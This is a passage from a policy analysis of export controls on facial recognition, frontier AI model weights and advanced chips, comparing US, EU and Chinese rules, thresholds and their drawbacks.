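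Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI, add a military argument. Armed forces have used commercial facial recognition in Ukraine, Gaza and the West Bank, but the munitions list does not cover it because it was not designed for a weapon. Mistakes are also more likely in war, where dust and poor light degrade images and civilians are mixed with fighters. They recommend that states consider widening either their lists or their catch-all controls, especially where machine learning makes large-scale misuse easier.

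### Crime-control items in US law

The United States has listed policing equipment for human rights reasons since the 1970s, though none of the multilateral regimes requires it. These are crime-control items under the EAR. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the list, stun guns and shock batons need a licence for every destination except Canada. The rules for shotguns depend on barrel length and, for longer barrels, also on whether the buyer is a police force. A single entry can therefore combine a technical measurement with a condition about the buyer.

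BIS generally approves exports of crime-control items unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights. The policy's stated purpose, quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Proposed Rules Call for Significant Restrictions on Facial Recognition Technologies, Defense Services* (2024), includes deterring abuses and distancing the United States from them. In October 2020 BIS extended the human rights test to nearly all other listed items. But officials can apply the test only when an exporter needs a licence, and a company selling unlisted software usually does not need one.

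BIS began to consider facial recognition in July 2020, when it asked the public about new controls on surveillance technology. Of the 22 comments it received, 11 favored controls on users and uses over new list entries. Exporters warned that the products were widespread, that a list entry would be too broad and hurt American companies, and that technical change would soon make it obsolete. Other commenters described governments using facial recognition to follow people's movements and link them to profiles containing fingerprints, iris scans and DNA. Four years later, BIS proposed both list controls and controls on users and uses.

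### The BIS proposal of July 2024

BIS described its plan as two new controls on facial recognition, but both would have been added to existing entries. It would have added "facial recognition systems" to 3A981, which covers polygraphs, fingerprint equipment and electronic tags for prisoners. It would also have added a paragraph to 3D980, the related software entry, covering programs "specially designed" to analyse and match faces, fingerprints or voices as part of facial recognition. Technology for these systems would have come under a third existing entry, 3E980.

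The proposal's introduction describes a narrower control than its draft entries do. In the introduction, BIS wrote of systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", and SIPRI and the human rights groups described the proposal in similar terms. Neither draft entry contains that phrase. Under the wording that would have become law, a facial recognition system would have needed a licence even if it was not designed for scanning crowds, unless an exclusion applied.

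The exclusions were meant for everyday products. A note to 3A981 excluded systems for detection or authentication, as opposed to identification, and products that give individuals access to personal devices or facilities. The software paragraph excluded programs "solely" for detecting people or objects, or for authenticating people for such access. The word "solely" could have mattered a great deal, because a company may sell the same matching program to phone makers and police forces, and a program that did both jobs would not have qualified for the exclusion.

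BIS named cameras, data storage, computers and algorithms as the major components of a facial recognition system, but it would not have controlled all of them. Entry 3A981 covers only components and accessories specially designed for the listed equipment, so an ordinary security camera or server would probably have stayed outside it. A camera built for one company's face-scanning system might have needed a licence.

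Exporters would have needed a licence to send these items to any country in the first crime-control column of the BIS country chart, which covers most countries other than close US allies. BIS justified the control on human rights grounds alone, but a list entry applies to every buyer, so it would have covered armies as well as police forces.

The proposal also contained a new rule, 744.25, for "foreign-security end users". BIS defined these as bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in their official duties, from national ministries down to town police. Prisons, labour camps, forensic laboratories and private contractors doing similar work could also count, but ambulance, fire and rescue services would not. The rule covered countries under a US arms embargo, state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo. Exporters who knew their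 customer was such a body would have needed a licence for anything on the Commerce Control List, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial if there was an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses.

Rule 744.25 applied only to listed items, so it would not have covered unlisted facial recognition software unless BIS sent the exporter a notice. The list entry would have brought the software under the rule. BIS also planned to restrict US persons from supporting foreign security bodies, but only those it had specifically marked on the Entity List.

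### Public comments and the fate of the proposal

The human rights groups thought rule 744.25 covered too few countries. They gave the example of a police command centre in Kyrgyzstan that was expanding its use of facial recognition. Kyrgyzstan had recently agreed to share data with Russia, which could help the Russian government find men who had fled military service. Kyrgyzstan is not under a US arms embargo, so the rule would not have applied. The facial recognition entry probably would have applied, since it used a much longer list of countries. However, the command centre could still have bought other listed equipment that did not need a licence for Kyrgyzstan.

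The groups also wanted BIS to list a wider category, "remote biometric identification", alongside facial recognition. This category would cover any system that picks one person out of many by face, eyes, voice, walk or another bodily feature. Without it, a government that could not buy face-matching software might film a demonstration and identify people by the way they walked.

Universities worried about vague definitions. AUECO's *Comments on Export Administration Regulations* (2024), from an association of university export control officers, supported the aim of protecting human rights but asked BIS to define "facial recognition systems". The association also noted that shops, libraries and schools all "monitor" people, as do research centres that track epidemics. Under the rule on security bodies, a cautious American university might therefore seek a licence before sending a low-risk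 vaccine to such a centre in China, and wait weeks or months for an answer. The facial recognition entry would not have affected vaccines.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, welcomed the exclusions but said they did not cover everything in a modern car. Some cars watch the driver's face for signs of inattention, and some recognise the driver and adjust the seat, mirrors and radio. Watching for inattention might count as detection, which BIS had excluded. Recognising the driver identifies a person without giving anyone access to anything, and it was unclear whether the exclusions applied. BIS had mentioned cars in its introduction but left them out of the draft note, and the alliance asked BIS to add them.

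There is no sign that BIS adopted any of this. As of November 2025, SIPRI had found no evidence of approval. Base's *ECCN 3A981*, a third-party copy of the entry's heading, still lists polygraphs and fingerprint equipment but not facial recognition. BIS also seems not to have adopted the companion proposal on military customers, since the item list it would have abolished was still in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

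### The EU rule on covert surveillance

The European Union also restricts some exports for human rights reasons. Its torture regulation, for example, controls goods that governments could use for executions or torture. For surveillance technology, the EU chose a catch-all control.

The Commission's 2016 draft of a new dual-use regulation included biometrics in its definition of cyber-surveillance items. According to SIPRI, industry and member states feared the effect on European companies, and the final regulation of 2021 left the word out. The regulation did introduce a catch-all in Article 5 for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

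Under Article 5, as under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, and an exporter who is aware of the intended use must report it. But Article 5 does not depend on an arms embargo, so in principle it could apply to a sale to the police of almost any country outside the EU.

The definition of a cyber-surveillance item does not cover many such sales. The item must be specially designed for the covert surveillance of people, by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under EU guidelines of October 2024, surveillance is covert when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance", and covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the item's design. The guidelines exclude surveillance cameras and similar tools. They leave open whether the rule covers facial recognition that works on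 data extracted from information and telecommunication systems.

Suppose a European company sells face-matching software to two police forces. One connects it to street cameras. Because passers-by can see the cameras, the surveillance counts as overt and Article 5 does not apply, even if the police use the software to arrest people for attending a protest. The other uses it to search photographs intercepted from private messages. Article 5 could apply here, because the senders do not expect the police to see the photographs and the data come from a telecommunication system.

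Photographs scraped from public social media pages are a harder case. They also come from an information system, but the seller could argue that anyone who posts a picture publicly should expect strangers to look at it. A critic could reply that people who post holiday pictures do not expect a foreign police force to put their faces in a database. With both scraped and intercepted pictures, the seller could also say that its software was a general product, not specially designed for covert use.

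BIS, by contrast, said in its 2024 proposal that there was no longer an "effective difference" between systems that need a person's active permission and systems that police can use secretly. People can see a street camera, but they cannot tell whether software behind it is looking up their names. On that view, the EU rule's distinction means little to the person being watched. It does help exporters, because they can tell more easily where a system gets its images than what the police will do with the results.

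### Phones, cars and shops

Many critics of listing facial recognition fear that the entry would also cover the systems in phones, airports and shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has dealt with a similar problem for fingerprints. Its guidance on entry 3A981, *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment*, explains that the entry is aimed at large systems that compare unknown prints with a database, which may hold millions. It does not cover door locks, laptop readers or other equipment that checks a claimed identity or searches a "known limited database". For sensors that could go into either kind of product, BIS recommends that exporters ask for an official classification.

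The same distinction would partly work for faces. A phone compares its user with one stored record, so an entry limited to searches of many records would not cover it. A car that recognises five members of a family searches several records, but all five have agreed to be in the system. An entry could therefore be limited to software designed to search for people who have not enrolled themselves. That would also exclude office doors and most airport gates, where travellers present themselves to the camera.

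The control would still cover software sold to shops. A shop that compares its customers with photographs of known thieves is doing what the police do at a protest, often with the same product. The company Herta, for example, markets its crowd-scanning software to police forces, shops, stadiums and public transport. No technical test could separate these customers if they all receive the same program. A government that wanted to spare shops could add a condition about the user, as US law does for some shotguns, and require a licence only for sales to public authorities and their contractors. But then a police force could buy through a reseller, and the control would again depend on what the exporter knows.

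The table applies three tests to some common products. The last column shows the design test just described, without any condition about the user.

| Product | BIS draft entries of 2024 | EU Article 5 | Design test: searches for people who have not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone that unlocks for its owner | Excluded | Not covered | Not covered |
| Car that adjusts to a recognised driver | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
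| Shop system that looks for known thieves | Covered | Not covered if the cameras are visible | Covered |
| Police system connected to street cameras | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Police system that searches intercepted photographs | Covered | Possibly covered | Covered |

A performance threshold could also spare small customers. An entry might apply only to software that can search more than a certain number of records or handle more than a certain number of cameras at once. Export officials are used to such limits, and exporters can measure their software against them.

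Numerical thresholds have drawbacks, however. The human rights groups note that a government may search a national identity database or only a short watch list, and a list of fifty journalists could fall below any sensible threshold. The customer often decides the size of the database after the sale. Computers also get faster, so officials would have to keep raising a speed limit or control more and more ordinary products. The design test would last longer, because the difference between unlocking a phone and searching a crowd does not depend on the computer's speed. It would require licences for more sales to shops, though officials could approve most of them quickly under the existing crime-control policy.

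An entry would be harder to avoid if it were based on what the software can do when the customer receives it. If it covered only software "specially designed" for mass surveillance, as the BIS introduction suggested, a company could point to its shop and airport customers and say that it had designed a general-purpose product.

### Foreign suppliers and the cost of acting alone

If a country restricts its own companies' exports of facial recognition, customers may buy from another country instead. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 1,600 international deals for AI products, with buyers in over 130 countries. Chinese companies accounted for about 200 of the facial recognition deals and American companies for about 130, which made China the largest exporter. SIPRI cites the paper in describing China as a leading supplier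 of facial recognition to police forces around the world.

The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These countries were not more likely to import AI from the United States, or other advanced technologies from China. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

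This fits the view that governments buy facial recognition to suppress opposition, but it does not prove it. A government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, without one causing the other. A count of deals also gives a trial at one airport the same weight as a national camera network, and it omits undisclosed contracts. The study also did not test what happens when an exporting country introduces a licence requirement.

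The findings both strengthen and weaken the case for a US list entry. They support the claim that the trade helps repressive governments. But they also suggest that much of the trade with those governments is Chinese, and a US entry would not normally stop a Chinese company from selling its own software. The economists therefore propose global trade rules for surveillance AI, arguing that its sale can harm people who have no say in the deal.

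American business groups have also argued that export controls lead customers to buy from foreign competitors. In the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024), 48 per cent of surveyed members reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls, and 30 per cent reported losing them to companies in other countries. These figures cover all export controls and come from companies that want fewer of them. They show that customers switch suppliers, but not how often they would do so for facial recognition, which Israeli and European companies also sell.

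In its comment on the proposed rules for military, intelligence and security customers, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argued that the United States could not keep adding controls that its allies did not share. The comment did not deal with the facial recognition entries. It wrongly said that EU end-use controls were limited to weapons of mass destruction, when Article 4 also covers some military uses and Article 5 covers surveillance. But it was right that no ally had a rule as broad as the one BIS was proposing for foreign police.

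BIS expected the whole proposal to create little paperwork, with fewer than 200 licence applications taking about half an hour each, or less than 100 hours in total. That estimate leaves out the time companies would spend checking customers and the sales they would lose while waiting. It is also hard to check, because facial recognition has no clear code in US export statistics. The human rights groups asked BIS and the Census Bureau to create suitable codes and publish more detailed figures on licences.

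How much foreign substitutes matter depends on the purpose of the control. A control meant to keep a capability from a hostile army achieves little when the army can buy an equally good product from China. But one stated purpose of the crime-control policy is to keep American companies from taking part in repression, and listing facial recognition can serve that purpose even when the customer finds another supplier. The protesters would be no safer, however, so the human rights groups urged the United States to persuade other governments to adopt the same rules.

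The European Union would be the most useful partner. It could list facial recognition in its own regulation, as it did with quantum computers in 2025, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. American and European companies would then no longer lose sales to each other, though both could still lose them to Chinese and Israeli competitors.

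## The case for listing frontier models by size or capability

A control list can describe facial recognition by a function, such as searching a crowd for people who never enrolled, but frontier models have no single function to list. People who want them listed therefore describe them by size, measured by the computing used in training or the number of parameters, or by performance. The United States wrote an entry based on size in January 2025 but never enforced it. China published a draft in October 2026 that uses both size and performance.

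Supporters argue that the weights themselves are dangerous. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but anyone who obtains the weights can run it with a small fraction of those resources. By contrast, someone who buys missile drawings still has to build the missile.

Supporters add that a model can be dangerous even if nobody designed it for a weapon. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in their networks. Under the "specially designed" test, the agent was an ordinary programming tool. However, the group used Anthropic's service and did not hold the weights,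 so an entry for weights alone would not have stopped it. Supporters worry more about what such a group could do with its own copy, which no company would be monitoring.

A published threshold would also let developers and customers know in advance which models might need a licence. When the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences for two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

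### The US entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classified weights as technology, not software. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that total.

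The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies from a group of close allies. It did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting a model weaker than one anyone could download would achieve little. As open-weight models improved, the exclusion for closed models would have raised the effective threshold without a new rule.

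BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026. The rescission removes the worldwide licence requirement and the rule's other changes to the regulations. Those changes included the addition of 4E091, so the Commerce Control List should no longer contain any entry that depends on how much computing went into a model.

Few list-based controls on model weights remain. Even before the formal rescission, Cremean described US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at "niche, closed-weight AI". Otherwise the government relies on the rules for custom-made military software and on notices from BIS. The November rule restricts chips, but BIS justifies it on the grounds that the chips can produce models that could help design weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. The agency thus accepts much of the supporters' argument about danger,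 but it controls the hardware used to train the models.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and licence requirements. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) told journalists the same day that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

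The ministry called the revision routine and said it had changed the catalogue several times since 2001. The previous change, in July 2025, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, interprets the addition as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these methods. The AI entries also have a security purpose. The ministry warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use some of these techniques to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks.

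One prohibited item is technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, is only restricted. A large model could not be exported if it was trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive grade, and would need a licence if it was trained on "important data", the grade below.

The size and performance tests apply to the core technology of large models. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that a model would be restricted if it met any one of them:

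- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Rong applies these tests to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because they all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would also be covered because it ranks in the top ten. The draft would hardly affect most of them, because the ministries exempt technology that is already public, and all except ERNIE 5.0 have open versions. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) reports that a developer that openly releases a restricted model in future would get an automatic licence.

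The draft has separate tests for agents, which are systems that use a model to plan a task and carry it out in steps. Rong lists three, and an agent that met any one of them would be restricted. The first is breaking a job into a chain of 20 or more subtasks with 80 per cent accuracy and completing 90 per cent of them. The second is running 60 or more agents together, keeping their results 85 per cent consistent and taking no more than twice as long as a single agent. The third is being able to use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90 per cent of the time and combining three or more with the same rate of success. An agent would also be restricted if it met every condition in another set.

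A high-performing agent would move from the restricted to the prohibited group if its makers intended it specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a state-media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), explains that the same technology faces stricter control depending on where it is used and whom it serves. China would therefore consider an agent's purpose as well as its performance. In English, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) refers to agents that "serve" national defence, which suggests that the ban is mainly meant to stop China's own military systems from leaking abroad. A general-purpose agent that a foreign army wanted to buy would probably stay in the restricted group, and officials would have to consider the army's plans when deciding on the licence.

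The announcement immediately required companies to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and this rule lasts until a revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add further cases by notice. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. They report its recipient, destination, intended use and price. Exports already under way must be registered too. The planned licence requirement does not cover online use of a restricted model.

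The rule on foreign control would apply to deals like the sale of Manus, a Chinese-built agent whose company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Rong reports that Meta agreed that December to buy the company for between 2 and 2.5 billion dollars. A Chinese investment-review office prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it had ended the deal. A registration requirement could alert officials to such a transfer before it happened.

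Registration is much lighter than licensing. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences. Both companies are well known, and the report comes from a commentator defending the policy, so it is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a sensitive sale. The size and performance tests were still in draft when public comments closed on 15 November 2026.

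### The two designs compared

| | US entry 4E091 (January 2025) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations |
| Parameters | No test | At least 2 trillion |
| Performance | Excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model | Global top ten |
| Training data | No test | "Core data" prohibited, "important data" restricted |
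| Agents | No entry | Performance tests, with a ban on agents mainly for defence and similar uses |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |
| Destinations | Worldwide, with an exception for companies from close allies | All foreign destinations |
| Status | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 | Draft, with registration already required |

Both designs set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters, all active for every token, would therefore take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, just below the threshold. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would take about 1.01 × 10²⁶, just above it. China's draft would cover the version trained on 42 trillion tokens, and so would the US entry if its weights were closed and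 it was stronger than the best open model. The extra 5 per cent of text would make very little difference to what the model could do.

The parameter test can give a different result from the computing test, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1.9 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active at a time, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards the computing, which comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit. If the developer enlarged the model to 2.1 trillion parameters but kept 50 billion active, the computing would stay about the same. China would restrict the larger version, while the US entry would have covered neither.

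A model's rank can change even if the model does not. Suppose a Chinese company's model is below both size limits and ranks eleventh in the world in March, when the company agrees to install it on a foreign hospital's servers. In April a competitor withdraws a model, and the company's model moves up to tenth. The company now needs a licence for the installation, though it didn't need one when it made the agreement. Models would more often fall in rank as new ones are released. A model that ranked eighth in March could be twelfth by June, and the company could then export it without a licence.

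Small differences can also decide whether an agent meets the tests. An office assistant that connects to 199 outside tools would be below the limit on tools, and its customer might add the 200th after delivery. The number of tools has little to do with danger, since email, calendars, accounting programs and travel sites all count, and an agent that broke into networks might need only a dozen.

### Size as a measure of danger

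Officials like to measure models by the computing used to train them because a developer can estimate it before training begins and prove it afterwards from its records, and nobody has to agree on a test of intelligence. More computing has generally produced more capable models, so a high threshold leaves out most of the companies, universities and hobbyists that train small ones.

However, the number of operations used to train a model is only loosely connected to its ability. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that takes far fewer operations to train. Better methods and data also reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Some of the ability may also lie outside the weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, outside analysts found that the hackers' tools in the 2025 espionage campaign were unsophisticated and largely open source.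 The new elements were how the group had organised the agent's work and how much work the agent did. A threshold for weights would not cover that surrounding software, although China's agent tests try to address it.

Parameter counts are an even weaker guide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent above China's limit. The testers gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in a web browser's software and asked it to build working attacks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5.

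Both institutes tested only cyber skills, and Kimi K3's overall score depended on a single benchmark. The model still did better than any earlier open-weight model, so its size had some relevance. But an official could not have predicted from its parameter count alone how far it would trail the closed models.

Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results do not describe those models as customers normally use them. But a licensing officer reviewing an export of weights needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, because someone who has the weights can remove them.

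Defenders of size thresholds reply that a threshold decides only who has to apply for a licence, not who gets one. If a large model is harmless, officials can approve the export, and the developer has lost some time. This is a fair answer for models above the threshold, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below it, because nobody would apply for a licence. China's draft reduces this problem by covering any model that meets at least one of its tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has too few parameters to meet the size test, but its ranking would bring it under the controls.

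Another reply is to list models by their results on dangerous tasks, regardless of size. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that governments can do such testing quickly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the full weights by the 27th; the two institutes published their findings on the 23rd. Tests can also be inexpensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65.

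Even so, such results would be hard to write into a control list. Exporters have to classify their own products, and a developer could get a lower score by giving the model worse tools or less time. Public test questions also end up in training data. Success on the 20 subtasks in the Chinese agent tests also depends on what the subtasks are. The same agent might plan a holiday almost perfectly and fail at most stages of a network attack. Officials would have to specify the tasks, keep some of them secret and check the exporter's figures, perhaps by running the tests themselves. A size threshold needs none of this, which is probably why both countries started with one.

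Cremean's more basic objection is that licensing may not stop the ability from spreading. Before BIS lists an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American research and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean believes that most controls on AI software would be ineffective and that agencies have imposed so few for this reason. The Kimi K3 results are partial evidence of how far foreign development has come. In July 2026 the best closed American models could still do things that no open-weight model could, so a control on their weights would have protected a real lead. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the lead is narrowing. Cremean wants regulators to keep applying the three factors because the answer may change.

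### Thresholds that age and rankings that change

A fixed computing threshold covers more models every year. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half annually. If the computing used in training grew only as fast as spending, a threshold set at the level of today's largest training run would be between a quarter and a twelfth of the largest run two years later. Computing has also become cheaper, so the gap would be wider. China proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations 21 months after the United States did, and by then a model trained with that much computing was much less unusual.

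Governments can raise the threshold, and the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting some AI entries as the industry developed, so the published draft differed from the version of a few months earlier. Officials can evidently revise thresholds quickly while drafting, but some entries needed changes within months, and revising a law already in force usually takes longer. All 42 members would have to agree to change the Wassenaar lists.

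Raising a threshold can also be the wrong response. A model that could help an attacker in 2025 does not become harmless because developers have since built larger ones. The risk of cyber-attacks may fall as defenders use newer models to repair their software, but the risk from advice on making a biological weapon would not fall in the same way, because there is no equivalent repair for human vulnerability to disease. Dropping controls on models that are no longer advanced makes sense if a country wants to protect its technological lead, but less sense if it wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, unless the older models are already freely available and a licence would achieve little. The US followed this last reasoning when it excluded closed models weaker than the best open one.

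A top-ten test does not go out of date as models improve, because it ranks them against each other. But developers would need to know which ranking counted, since a model may lead in mathematics and do poorly at programming, and whether two versions of one model take up two places. Yuyuan Tantian praises the Chinese draft for giving companies clear numbers, so that they need not guess what the regulator wants. That is true of the computing and parameter tests but not of the top-ten test, because a company that signs a contract in March cannot know its ranking in June.

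Officials could remove much of this uncertainty with a few rules. They could publish the list of ten, update it on fixed dates and let the ranking on the day of the contract decide whether a delivery needs a licence. They could also keep a model on the list for a year or two after it left the top ten, so that a developer couldn't avoid the licence by waiting for a competitor's release. Each rule would make the test easier to follow but the list a little less current.

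### Small models built for military use

Size thresholds miss most of the AI that armed forces put into weapons. A model that finds tanks in thermal images has to run on a small chip inside a drone or missile, so it has a tiny fraction of a frontier model's parameters and takes far less computing to train. It would not appear in any ranking of general ability. Facial recognition models are also small by comparison and would be absent from such rankings. A government that relied only on 4E091, or on China's three tests for large models, would leave both kinds of model uncontrolled.

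Supporters can answer that the munitions list already covers small models made for weapons. They want the size entry to cover highly capable general models that have no military purpose.

China's draft goes somewhat further, because some of its entries do not depend on size. Yuyuan Tantian notes that a model trained on core or important data would be controlled however few parameters it had. A small model trained on sensitive Chinese military records might therefore be covered even if it had no connection to a particular weapon. The entries for malicious code and vulnerability searches cover technology for what it does, whatever its size. But the data test protects Chinese information and does not measure what a foreign buyer could do with the model. If a company trained a small model on public satellite pictures to count vehicles in car parks, an army could use it to count vehicles at an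 enemy base. Neither the size tests nor the data test would require a licence to sell that model.

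## The case for controlling computing power instead of models

The American and Chinese thresholds are both based on the number of operations used to train a model, and those operations run on chips. Some specialists would therefore control chips rather than models. A government that decides who can have tens of thousands of advanced chips also largely decides who can train a frontier model, and it can do so before the model exists.

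### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives several reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or weights. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips to particular customers. Officials can also count the operations a chip performs each second and roughly estimate what its owner could train.

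A chip can be in only one place at a time. If a hospital in Oslo buys a thousand chips, a foreign army can't use them unless the hospital sells them or rents them out. But if the hospital buys a copy of a model, someone can give the army another copy without the hospital noticing any loss.

Few companies supply the chips. According to *Beyond Chips*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, chips from US companies provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 per cent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. The machines that make chips also come from few suppliers, and the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 per cent of the value added in that market. The capacity figures don't show who owns the chips or where they are, and export controls depend on knowing both.

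### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, together with limits on the machines that make them. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded set limits on processing speed and on the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and brought those chips under the controls.

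In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out checks meant to keep the factories that make and package chips from producing controlled chips for a Chinese designer working through an intermediary.

US policy has also loosened at times. In January 2026, the Trump administration began allowing some exports to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's most capable chips. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that officials decide these sales case by case. Exporters must have safeguards to keep blacklisted organizations and military users from accessing the chips remotely.

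A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips, even through a subsidiary in Singapore, could still rent them from someone else's data centre in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

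### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that rescinded the control on model weights is meant mainly to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS calls the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

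The new BIS rule applies to the chips that make remote computing possible. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will decide applications case by case.

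"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s.

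If those 760 chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A customer just below the limit could not realistically train a model of that size from scratch, but it could adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might avoid the rule. The sites could count as linked if the company connected them to train one model, but it could still use them separately, for example to run ten copies of a finished model.

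The duty continues after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese games company. Those 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence. If the customer later wants to rent 800, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP and the operator would need a licence, even though no chip has moved. This applies even though the games company does no military business, because the test is where the customer has its headquarters.

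Operators that were supplying this much computing before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to buy new chips, but weaker for one that already has all it needs.

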